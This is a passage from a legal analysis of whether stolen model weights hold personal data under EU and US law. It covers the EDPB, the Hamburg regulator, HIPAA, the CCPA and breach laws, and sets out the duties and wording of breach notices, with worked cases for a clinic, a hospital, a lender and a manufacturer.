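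A model splits the name "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and its weights record how likely one token is to follow another in a given context. The Court of Justice has treated internet addresses, vehicle numbers and exam answers as personal data because each points to a particular person. HmbBfDI's first argument is that a token such as "ller" does not point to anyone, and neither do the relationships between tokens. It also rejects the comparison with encryption, because no key could restore the complete training data.

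Neither point seems decisive. Individual letters in an ordinary text file don't identify anyone either, and a file from which only one patient's diagnosis could be recovered would still contain information about that patient. The argument is stronger for the general knowledge in a large public model than for a model fine-tuned on notes that begin with a name and date of birth. Ronaghi and colleagues used such details to extract the diagnosis of a patient in the training data, which looks very much like the targeted link to a person that HmbBfDI could not find.

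It does acknowledge that fine-tuned models sometimes reproduce training data. Citing the same paragraph of *Breyer* as the EDPB, it argues that extraction may not count as a means of identifying anyone, because it takes expertise and money, the attacker needs the original training data to check the results, and the attack may be illegal.

Later findings undercut the claim about effort. Ronaghi and colleagues needed only a prompt, and Al Sahili and colleagues could usually tell real phone numbers from false ones using the model's probabilities, without the training data.

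The argument about illegality is harder to answer, because the Court did exclude illegal means of identifying people. But the argument fits theft poorly, since the people most likely to attack a stolen model have already broken the law to get it. The EDPB also tells regulators to consider unintended third parties. If regulators ignored everything a criminal might do, a hospital could call a file anonymous on the ground that only a criminal would try to identify the people in it.

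HmbBfDI meant the Hamburg paper to stimulate debate. The paper covers only language models, so it does not directly address the HIV clinic's risk score. In a footnote, HmbBfDI sets membership inference aside because such attacks show only that certain data was probably used in training, not that the model stores it. Another footnote cites the Danish regulator, which in 2023 compared a model to a statistical report whose totals are no longer personal data.

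The EDPB's opinion should carry more weight with regulators, who are supposed to apply it when they investigate a model. But it does not bind the courts, and an owner could still use the Hamburg arguments to contest a fine. The German federal regulator also treated the matter as open in 2025, when it held a *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models*, with the EDPB's opinion as part of the background.

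### Whose ability to identify people counts

Many training records carry a code in place of a name. A hospital that keeps the key linking codes to names can identify every patient, but the software company that trained the model may not be able to identify any. In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on a similar arrangement in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from people who lost money when the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed. It replaced their names with codes and sent the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, which did not have the key. Some of these people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

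The Court held that coded data is personal data for a holder only if that holder has means it is reasonably likely to use to identify the people concerned. But the Board could identify them itself, and its duty to inform them depended on its own position when it collected the comments, regardless of whether Deloitte could identify them.

The Court did not decide whose position matters for breach notification, which is a different duty. By analogy, a hospital that has the key can't call its weights anonymous merely because the thief doesn't have the key. The software company has a better argument, but it would weaken if the thief could match the coded notes to names using data from another breach.

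In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing this approach into the definition of personal data, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes the proposed test as whether a specific entity can identify a person, given the means that entity is likely to use. The proposal would probably have changed little for the family practice, which has its own patients' records. It might have let a company that hosts the weights but has none of the records treat the weights as anonymous, even though the practice could not.

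In a joint opinion in February 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS, the regulator for the EU's own institutions, urged lawmakers not to adopt the change, which they thought would go beyond the Court's case law and weaken protection (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). Member states also opposed the change. They agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that this position would keep the existing definition.

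The Council, which represents the member states, would add wording on coded data and on when someone is identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). An earlier draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), included a paragraph on passing coded data to a third party who can identify the people in it. That paragraph appears to be meant for deliberate sharing, and it is unclear whether it would help with a theft.

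The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position. Tar (2026), in *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*, reports that Marina Kaljurand, who is drafting it, also wants to keep the existing definition of personal data. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament's position in February, after which the institutions can begin negotiating. The existing definition applies to stolen models until they agree to change it, and the Commission's version now looks unlikely to be adopted.

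### What copyright courts made of weights

In November 2025, courts in two copyright cases reached different conclusions about whether a model's weights contained works it was trained on. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a Munich court held that the model's weights contained the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts, and that storing them as probabilities made no difference. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that an image generator's weights were not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs because the finished model did not store them.

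The courts disagreed partly because the evidence before them differed. The Munich court had seen the model produce the lyrics, whereas Getty argued that it was enough for Stability to have copied the photographs while making the model. Both are first-instance rulings. The Munich judgment was not final when the court gave it, and the London judge allowed Getty to appeal on this point, so an owner should check what the higher courts have done before relying on either.

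Neither ruling decides whether weights are personal data. Copyright protects the form of a work, while data protection covers information about a person in any form. A model can reveal a patient's HIV status without repeating any text it was trained on, or recite a website's disclaimer, which may be copying but reveals nothing about anyone. However, the Munich ruling makes it harder to argue that weights can't contain something just because they store it as probabilities.

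### American definitions

In the United States, whether stolen weights count as personal data depends on who owned the model and where the patients live. Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) said the Hamburg paper was intensifying an international debate. A month later, California enacted AB 1008, a law that conflicts with the Hamburg paper's position.

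For a clinic, the first law to check is usually HIPAA. It applies to most health-care providers, to health insurers and to contractors that handle patient data for them. Protected health information under HIPAA is, with a few exceptions, information that meets three conditions:

1. A provider, insurer or similar body created or received it.
2. It relates to someone's health, care or payment for care.
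3. It identifies the person, or there is a reasonable basis to believe that someone could use it to do so.

It can be in any form or medium. The definition neither mentions nor excludes weights, and "any form" makes it hard to argue, based on tokens, that they fall outside it.

HIPAA does not count de-identified information as protected health information, and it allows two methods of de-identification. One of them, Safe Harbor, requires the owner to remove 18 kinds of identifiers and to have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify someone. If a hospital did this properly before training, the weights should not contain protected health information, even if the model reproduces whole passages. But if the de-identification software missed names, as the programs tested by Palacios and colleagues did, the notes never met the standard and the hospital can't rely on Safe Harbor.

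The other way is for a qualified expert to determine and document that the risk of identification is very small. An expert could in principle assess the weights themselves, perhaps using a patient-by-patient audit. But the rule covers the risk from an "anticipated recipient", and an expert who considered only the clinic's own doctors has not assessed what a thief could do. A European assessment has the same gap after a theft.

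AB 1008 comes closest to answering the question. It amended California's general privacy law, the CCPA, to state that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", such as compressed or encrypted files and "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". This almost directly rejects the Hamburg thesis. A model needs other software to run, so it is unclear whether a file of weights alone is a "system". A court might well decide that it is, because the thief can download that software for free.

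AB 1008 protects victims of a theft less than its wording suggests. The CCPA applies mainly to larger for-profit businesses, and it largely exempts patient data covered by HIPAA or California's medical privacy law and much of the customer data that banks hold under federal law. Most importantly, the duty to notify people comes from a separate California breach law, which defines personal information more narrowly and which AB 1008 did not change. The CCPA's own right to sue after a breach relies on a similarly narrow list of data types.

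State breach laws typically cover a person's name combined with one of several listed types of data. California's list includes Social Security numbers, financial account details, and medical, health-insurance and genetic information. Massachusetts covers a name with a Social Security number, a driver's license or state identity card number, or a financial account number, so a named patient's diagnosis alone does not qualify. These laws were written for databases, where an owner can look up which columns the thief copied.

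Many breach notification laws exempt encrypted data. Training a model on data doesn't encrypt it under California's definition, which requires a generally accepted security technology. An owner might claim that the weights are as unreadable as encrypted data, but a thief can run the model without a key.

### The two thefts compared

The table shows how each rule would apply to the imaginary thefts if neither owner had removed identifiers before training. Several answers are predictions, because courts have hardly begun to consider such cases.

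| Rule | Model that reproduces notes | HIV risk score open only to membership inference |
|---|---|---|
| EDPB | Personal data | Probably personal data, if the attack is realistic for any patient |
| HmbBfDI | Not personal data, though its outputs can be | Outside the paper, but its reasoning suggests not |
| Commission's proposed definition | Personal data for the practice, perhaps not for a company without the records | The same |
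| HIPAA | Very likely protected | Uncertain |
| CCPA after AB 1008 | Covered by the wording, but patient data is largely exempt | Doubtful, and largely exempt |
| California breach law | Probably covered if the model links names to medical facts | Probably not covered |
| Massachusetts breach law | Covered only if it links names to listed numbers | Not covered |

The first model is the easier case because, apart from the Hamburg paper, the rules differ mostly in which facts they protect. An owner can therefore use the results of an extraction test almost directly, by checking whether the recovered text includes a name and which of a rule's listed items appear beside it. The Massachusetts law would cover a model that outputs a named patient's Social Security number, but not one that outputs only that patient's name and psychiatric history.

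The risk score is a harder case because the thief needs a patient's blood-test results before learning anything from the model. An owner could argue that all the information about that patient comes from the thief's own file and none from the weights. But a thief who stole a list of the clinic's patients' names, each scrambled by a fixed formula, would also have to supply a name, scramble it the same way and check whether the result was on the list. European regulators still treat scrambled identifiers of this kind as personal data if someone can link them back to people. A membership test on the HIV model likewise lets a thief check whether a particular person was one of the clinic's patients.

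Unlike the list, a membership test often gives the wrong answer. If the test's overall AUC were 0.54 and no patient's were far above that, the thief would learn almost nothing, and the clinic could reasonably claim that the likelihood was insignificant. The claim fails if an audit finds even one patient whom a realistic attacker could pick out with confidence. Differential privacy could support the claim better than a failed attack can, if epsilon is around 1 and the guarantee covers all of a patient's records.

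American breach laws fit this theft worst, because the model contains no names and the fact it reveals, that someone was a patient of the clinic, is not a field the thief could have read in a stolen table. HIPAA is the most likely exception, since it would plainly protect the fact that a named man attends an HIV clinic if an employee disclosed it. HIPAA's definition leaves open whether the clinic also disclosed that fact by losing a model that can confirm it.

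## Deciding whom to notify, when and of what

The first legal deadline after a theft can pass long before anyone settles whether the weights are personal data. A European hospital normally has 72 hours to report a breach to its regulator. A patient-by-patient audit that takes 25 days on one machine would need nine machines to finish in that time, even if the hospital started immediately. The owner therefore has to base its first decisions on what it already knows about the model.

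The table gives the main rules as they stood in December 2026.

| Rule | Who receives the notice | Deadline | What triggers the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | Data protection regulator | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk |
| GDPR, Article 34 | The people affected | Without undue delay | A breach likely to put people at high risk |
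| HIPAA | Patients and the US health department, sometimes the media | 60 days after discovery, with more time to tell the department about small breaches | A breach of unsecured health information, unless the clinic shows a low probability of compromise |
| FTC Safeguards Rule | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | 30 days after discovery | Theft of unencrypted information on at least 500 consumers |
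| SEC Regulation S-P | Customers | 30 days after becoming aware | Likely access to sensitive information, unless an investigation finds serious harm unlikely |
| California SB 53 | State emergency office | 15 days after discovery | Theft of a frontier model's weights that results in death or injury |

### The European thresholds

Article 33 of the GDPR requires an organisation to report a breach to the regulator unless the breach is "unlikely to result in a risk" (quoted in LexBlog, 2025). Article 34 requires it to tell the people affected only if the breach is likely to result in a high risk to their rights and freedoms. Risk depends on both the severity and the probability of harm. A small chance of exposing someone's HIV status may therefore be a high risk, while a good chance of confirming that someone once had a chest X-ray may not be.

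The 72 hours start when the organization becomes aware of the breach, which the EDPB's breach guidelines define as being reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. A hospital might argue that it can't be certain until an audit shows that the weights hold personal data, but the guidelines also call for a prompt investigation. It is safer to send a short report within 72 hours and add details later, which Article 33 allows. The first report can describe the model and its training data and explain that tests are still running.

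Article 34 has an exemption for data that the organization had made unintelligible to unauthorized people, for example by encrypting it. The exemption would apply if a thief copied an encrypted backup of the weights without the key, but not if the thief copied them from a server where they were ready to run.

The Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would extend the deadline for notifying the regulator of a breach to 96 hours and limit the duty to higher-risk breaches, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The EU's data protection regulators support both changes, according to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. Parliament has yet to agree on its position, and Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) said in November that no obligation had changed yet.

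If the change passes, a hospital that judges the risk from a stolen model to be moderate could decide not to tell the regulator. The June draft of the member states' position, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would still require the hospital to assess the risk and document the breach. The hospital would therefore be making a difficult technical judgment even though it has the most to lose from reporting. The draft also asks the EDPB to draw up and publish lists of circumstances that are and are not likely to create a high risk. If those lists covered stolen models, owners would have much clearer guidance than they have now on whether to notify.

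Another part of the draft covers sensitive data that ends up in an AI model by accident. Developers who find such data would have to remove it. If that is technically impossible or would take a manifestly disproportionate effort, they would have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. This could matter to a bank that trains a model on complaint letters in which customers mention illnesses, since a thief who took the model would be a third party with access to that data. The rule probably would not cover a hospital that deliberately trains on patient notes, because it would expect them to contain health data.

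Reporting may stay complicated even if the deadline changes. According to The Brussels Times, the Council wants each member state to have its own entry point for incident reports, instead of the Commission's single EU one. In a White & Case article (2026), the lawyer Hickman doubts that even a single entry point would help much, because one incident can trigger duties under several EU laws. Regulators in different countries may also start proceedings over the same facts.

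### HIPAA's four factors

HIPAA presumes a breach when someone obtains protected health information without permission, unless the clinic shows a "low probability that the protected health information has been compromised", using an assessment of at least four factors. The rule is in *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* (2009), published in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations. The presumption doesn't settle whether a model's weights contain such information. But a clinic that assumes they don't, without having tested the model, will have little evidence to show an investigator.

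One factor is what kind of information the thief obtained, including which identifiers it contains and how likely someone is to re-identify patients from it. For a stolen model, assessing this factor depends on the audit's results. The risk is high if the model outputs diagnoses when given names and birth dates. It is much lower for a classifier trained on properly de-identified scans, especially if no patient's membership score stands out.

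The clinic must also consider who obtained the information. A researcher at another hospital who downloaded the wrong file has professional duties and little reason to attack the model. An extortion group has no such duties, has more reason to attack the model, and may publish the weights. The thief's apparent lack of skill is weak reassurance, since Ronaghi and colleagues extracted diagnoses just by prompting their model, and a thief can sell the file to someone more capable.

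Another factor is whether anyone "actually acquired or viewed" the information. The owner of a lost laptop can sometimes recover it and show that nobody opened the files, but the clinic can't examine the thief's computer. It could argue that the thief doesn't acquire a patient's history until the model produces it, but someone who copies a database acquires all of it without reading any. The database comparison seems more natural for a model that readily reproduces its training data, though the clinic's argument is stronger if the model only helps someone test a guess.

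The last factor is how far the clinic has reduced the risk. The hospital researcher might credibly assure the clinic that the file is gone, but a criminal's promise to delete a copy deserves little trust. If the model memorized passwords or account numbers, the clinic can change them, but it can't change a diagnosis or repair the stolen copy.

After a criminal theft, the privacy audit is therefore the clinic's main hope of showing low probability, and the rule gives no number for "low". Suppose an audit estimates that each of 10,000 patients independently has a 0.01 percent chance of exposure. The chance that at least one of them is exposed is

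1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 = 63 percent.

A clinic would judge the probability of compromise to be low for each patient separately, but might not for the dataset as a whole. The duty to notify covers each person whose information the clinic reasonably believes someone accessed or acquired. That wording gives some support to assessing patients individually, but the rule doesn't specify how to do so for a model.

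HIPAA requires the clinic to notify patients without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days at most. If the breach affects at least 500 people, the clinic must tell the health department at the same time as the patients. If it affects fewer than 500, the clinic can report to the department within 60 days after the end of the calendar year. If it affects more than 500 residents of one state, the clinic must also tell prominent media outlets there.

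A breach counts as discovered, and the notification period starts, when any employee or agent of the clinic knows of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. That can be before the clinic's managers hear about the theft. If the model was stolen from a software vendor, the vendor has up to 60 days to tell the clinic. Unless the vendor is legally the clinic's agent, the clinic then has up to 60 more days to notify patients, so a patient could wait 120 days. The vendor must also identify each affected patient as far as possible, which it can't do without a list of the patients whose records were in the training data.

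### Lenders and investment firms

The Federal Trade Commission's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2023), known as the Safeguards Rule, covers financial companies under the agency's jurisdiction, such as many non-bank lenders. Banks report to their own regulators. The rule requires a company to report the theft of unencrypted customer information on at least 500 consumers. Unauthorized access counts as acquisition unless the company has reliable evidence to the contrary. Once a thief has acquired the information, the company must report it even if an audit suggests that misuse is unlikely.

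The company can still argue that it lost no customer information, which the rule defines as records containing non-public personal information about a customer. Neither that definition nor the FTC's explanation of it mentions models. A logistic regression with 30 weights looks nothing like such a record. The argument is weaker for a random forest whose file stores enough counts for someone to rebuild customers' rows, as Ferry and colleagues did with small samples.

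The Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Regulation S-P covers brokers, investment advisers and similar firms. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2024) describes the regulation's notification duty as a presumption. A covered firm must notify customers unless a reasonable investigation finds that nobody has used their sensitive information, or is reasonably likely to use it, in a way that causes substantial harm or inconvenience. The SEC's *Regulation S-P Small Entity Compliance Guide* gives the same test. An audit could therefore support a decision not to notify, unlike under the FTC rule.

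Regulation S-P's definition of sensitive information also suits stolen models better than most definitions do. It includes customer information that could cause harm "in conjunction with any other information", as quoted in Mondaq's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Regulation S-P That Require Reporting Breaches*. A thief usually needs side information to attack a model, so a firm can't dismiss the risk just because the weights reveal nothing by themselves.

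### California's AI incident law

SB 53 is one of the few laws that mention the theft of model weights, but it will rarely if ever apply to a specialized model. It covers frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations including fine-tuning, as PolicyRisk summarizes it. A common estimate is six operations per weight for each token of training text. If the notes in the study by Ronaghi and colleagues averaged 1,000 tokens, fine-tuning took about

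6 × 9 billion weights × 1.1 billion tokens ≈ 6 × 10^19 operations.

That is less than a millionth of the threshold. Adding the base model's training wouldn't change the answer. If that model had trained on 40 trillion tokens, the total would be about 2 × 10^24, still nearly 50 times below the threshold.

A hospital that fine-tuned a much larger public model might come closer to being covered, though it isn't clear how the law would treat it. But the theft of weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury", as Mayer Brown (2025) quotes the law. Exposing someone's medical history doesn't meet that test, so the 15-day deadline reported in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) would not apply to an ordinary privacy breach.

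### Industrial secrets

No general law requires a manufacturer to announce that someone stole its trade secrets, and its duties to notify come mainly from contracts. A customer that shares drawings under a confidentiality agreement will often require prompt notice if they leak. The agreement's wording determines whether this requirement also applies to a stolen model trained on the drawings. Some agreements cover only the documents, but others also cover anything derived from them, which would more easily include a model.

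Trade-secret law gives the manufacturer another reason to act quickly. In the EU and the United States, the law protects information only if its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, and a manufacturer that ignores a theft will find it harder to show later that it took them. Publication can also end the protection, so the manufacturer may want a court order before a rival uses the model or the thief posts it.

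Some companies also have to report serious cyber incidents that expose no personal data. The EU's NIS2 directive covers many makers of medical devices, vehicles and machinery, and requires an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident. Severe financial loss can make an incident significant, so the theft of a valuable model might qualify. In the United States, a 2023 SEC rule gives listed companies four business days to disclose a cyber incident after they decide it is material to investors.

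### A language model tuned on identifiable notes

Suppose someone steals a model from a group of family practices. The model was fine-tuned on notes about 27,000 patients, with their names left in. Before the theft, the group had tested the model and found that it sometimes reproduced a patient's history when given details from an appointment reminder.

In Europe, the group should report to its regulator within 72 hours and write to the patients soon afterwards. Stolen diagnoses can lead to blackmail or discrimination, so the risk to patients is likely to be high. In the United States, the group should notify the patients, the health department and probably the media. It has no reason to wait for more testing, which might show which patients are most exposed but is very unlikely to show a low probability of compromise.

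The letters should go to everyone in the training data, because a list based on extraction tests would miss patients whose details another prompt might recover. Each letter should also warn that the model can invent details, so a blackmailer who claims to know someone's diagnosis may be wrong. The group won't know whether the thief has asked about a particular patient or what the model answered.

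### An X-ray classifier with a few exposed patients

Suppose a hospital's classifier, trained on chest X-rays from 10,500 patients, is stolen before the hospital has audited it. A full audit with 200 comparison models would take 25 days on the hospital's one available machine. An audit with 20 would take two and a half days, just within the European deadline, and would probably find patients whom an attack identifies almost perfectly. The hospital should start the small audit, send its regulator a first report and then run the full audit.

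Suppose the full audit gives an overall AUC of 0.62 but finds 115 patients with an AUC of 0.9 or more. For such a patient, an attack that wrongly flags 1 percent of non-members catches about 30 percent of members. A thief who initially put the chance that the hospital trained on the patient's X-ray at 50 percent could raise it to about 97 percent after a positive result.

If the patients came from the whole hospital, that result reveals little. The thief needs the X-ray to run the test, so they already know that the patient had one. The hospital could reasonably update its report to the regulator without writing to patients. Under HIPAA, it could use the same facts to argue that the probability of compromise is low, although a cautious lawyer might still advise notice.

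If the classifier instead detects pneumonia in people with HIV, the hospital should write to all 10,500 patients, because being in the training data reveals that a patient has HIV, which an X-ray doesn't show. The 115 patients already singled out need to know most urgently, but HIV is permanent and nobody can recall the stolen weights, so a better attack could expose others later. The letter can say that the tests reliably singled out about 1 percent of patients, and offer each patient a private way to learn their own result.

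The hospital must also take care that its letter doesn't expose the patient's private information. If the letter mentions an HIV dataset, family members who read it could learn more about the patient than the thief ever learns from the model. A short letter that asks the patient to call or log in may be safer, if the law allows the hospital to give the required details that way.

### A credit model with a per-customer epsilon of 1

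A thief steals an online lender's credit model, which was trained on the records of 40,000 borrowers. The model's differential privacy guarantee covers all of a borrower's records and all the tuning, with an epsilon of 1 and a negligible delta. If the thief thinks there is a 5 percent chance that someone was in the data, access to the model can raise that estimate to at most 12.5 percent. Being in the data reveals only that the person had a loan.

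The lender should first check the software for errors and find out whether the thief also took anything the guarantee doesn't cover, such as the random seed or a log with sample records.

If every check passes, the lender has good reason not to notify customers. A European lender could argue that the model is anonymous, or at least that risk is unlikely. An investment firm could use the guarantee in the investigation that Regulation S-P requires. Not notifying is harder to justify under the FTC rule, which has no exemption for low risk, so the lender would have to argue that these weights are not records containing customer information.

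Reporting to the FTC seems unnecessary if the lender has independently checked the guarantee, but it should keep a written explanation of its decision in case the FTC disagrees. The form is short, and the FTC estimated that filling it in would cost about $330 in staff time. However, the agency also planned to publish the notices, so an unnecessary report could alarm customers.

The guarantee doesn't limit what a thief could learn from general patterns, such as which combinations of postcode and income predict default. The lender may not know which of those patterns could help a competitor or harm the people who fit them.

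### A defect detector with no personal data

Suppose someone steals a car-parts maker's model for finding cracks in photographs of metal castings. The maker should check whether the training data includes personal data, because factory photographs can show workers' faces and log files often contain operators' names. If there is none, data protection law doesn't require the maker to notify anyone.

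The maker should still tell its insurer and, if their contracts require it, the customers whose castings appear in the photographs. It should also check within the first day whether NIS2 applies. The maker may not know whether a rival could recover the shape of a customer's unreleased part or estimate the defect rate from the stolen model. It can investigate by training a comparison model without that customer's photographs, but contractual deadlines may pass before it finishes.

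### Wording the notice

These invented statements show how far each owner's evidence goes.

| Stolen model | The evidence supports | The owner should avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | "In our tests, the model sometimes reproduced parts of patients' notes." | "The thief did not take any medical records." |
| X-rays | "Our tests could confirm for about 1 percent of patients that we had used their scans." | "The stolen file contains no patient data." |
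| Credit | "Our training method limits what the model can reveal about any one customer." | "Nobody can learn anything about our customers from the model." |
| Defects | "We used photographs of your castings to train the model." | "Your designs are safe." |

Companies often write that they have "no evidence of misuse". After a model theft, this is nearly always true but gives the reader almost no information, because the thief runs the model on a private machine. A company that uses the phrase should add that it cannot see what the thief does.

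HIPAA allows a clinic to send its notice in several mailings as information becomes available. The clinic can therefore explain in an early letter what it has lost and what it is still testing, then report the results in a later one, even if they are worse than expected.

### Competing disclosure policies

Regulators wrote these rules mainly for files of records, so applying them to model weights usually requires some inference. One option is to presume that a stolen model is a breach unless an audit shows low risk. HIPAA already applies this kind of presumption once someone has obtained protected health information, but none of the rules described here extends it to every model trained on such information.

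The main argument for the presumption is that only the owner has the training records and can run a proper audit. The presumption also puts the burden of uncertainty on the organization that built the model. Without the presumption, an owner could benefit from never testing the model, since nobody else could show that it leaked training data.

The presumption would also cause many unnecessary warnings. A small clinic that can't afford an audit would have to notify everyone, even if its model had memorized nothing. Patients who receive several such letters may start to ignore them, including one about a real exposure. A weak audit could cause the opposite problem by passing a model that had memorized sensitive data, as the single average score in Eniolade's instructions might have done.

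Another option is to notify people only when there is evidence that someone has extracted their data. Industry groups made a related argument about ordinary breaches, asking the FTC to require reports only if harm had occurred or was likely. The FTC had proposed a test based on likely misuse but dropped it, partly because companies could avoid reporting by underestimating the likelihood. Extending that debate to an extraction test for stolen weights is an inference, but the FTC's objection is even stronger there.

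Investigators may find rows stolen from an ordinary database for sale, but someone who steals a model can extract one person's history and use it for blackmail without leaving a trace the owner could find. Notifying people only after evidence of extraction appears would therefore mean waiting for victims to come forward. This policy makes more sense if the owner's own extraction tests count as evidence, but then the owner must be required to run them, which brings the policy close to presuming that the data was exposed.

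The case for limiting notices is strongest when a model reveals only whose records were in an unremarkable dataset. Writing to 10,500 people because someone could confirm that 115 of them had a chest X-ray would probably worry more people than it helped. A threshold for notification based on the harm a correct guess could cause would handle such cases better than one based on proof of extraction.

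A regulator could also waive notice for models trained with strong differential privacy, as breach laws do for encrypted data. This too is an inference from existing rules, which don't provide for it. HIPAA exempts only data secured by methods that the US health department has listed, which are encryption and destruction, so the department would have to add differential privacy to the list. The FTC rule also exempts encrypted information and has no equivalent exemption for training with differential privacy.

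Such an exemption would solve several of the problems with audits. The owner would know before a theft whether it was exempt, and the limit would still hold as attacks improved. The exemption would also reward developers for accepting some loss of accuracy.

A thief without the key learns essentially nothing from well-encrypted data, but differential privacy permits limited leakage that depends on epsilon. At an epsilon of 8, the guarantee alone rules out very little. The FTC withdraws its encryption exemption if the thief also gets the key, and a regulator exempting differentially private models would need a similar condition for a stolen random seed. The regulator would also have to require that the guarantee cover all of a person's records, that it include tuning, and that the software be independently checked.

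Presuming a breach unless the model has strong, verified differential privacy seems the best of these options. Owners without that guarantee could still rebut the presumption with an audit, and a small audit or a first report could serve until the full results arrive. The presumption should apply only where a successful attack could cause real harm, which would prevent many needless notification letters.

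Later improvements in attacks remain a problem under all these rules. A hospital that decides against notice may learn years later, from a newly published attack, that its stolen model exposes patients after all. HIPAA's deadline runs from the discovery of the breach, and the rule has no explicit provision for later discoveries about its consequences. It could reasonably be read to require a new assessment, but that is again an inference. A hospital can avoid relying on that reading by scheduling repeat audits for as long as the data stays sensitive.

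### What to record before any theft

An owner can do much of this work when it releases the model, and then needs only to check the results after a theft.

| Record | What it lets the owner do |
|---|---|
| A list of the people and records in each training run, with dates and deletions | Identify whom to notify and which checkpoints matter |
| The base model's name and the private data used to train it | Find older records that the current training list leaves out |
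| A random group of people left out of training and tuning | Test the stolen weights within hours |
| Each person's audit score, with the attacks and settings used | Meet a 72-hour deadline without training new models |
| Any planted records and the coin flips that decided which to include | Measure leakage from that training run |
| Epsilon, delta, the unit of privacy and what the guarantee covers | Show what the guarantee limits |
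| An inventory of every file stored with the model | Work out what the thief took |
| Contracts that require notice, with their deadlines | Reach suppliers and customers in time |

The held-out group should consist of whole patients, not individual notes. A small clinic may not want to leave many patients' records out of training, but without such a group it may have no fair comparison for an audit.

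The owner should encrypt these records and store them separately from the model. A thief who finds the training list beside the weights doesn't need membership inference, because they can read who was in the data. The same folder might contain the audit scores, from which the thief would learn whom to target first, or the random seed, which the thief could use to remove the privacy noise.

Keeping a training list also conflicts with deleting data that the owner no longer needs. If a patient asks a clinic to erase their records, the model trained on them may retain some of that information. If the law allows, the clinic could delete the notes but keep a protected entry showing which model versions used them and how to reach the patient. Without that entry, the clinic might not be able to warn the patient if someone later stole the model.
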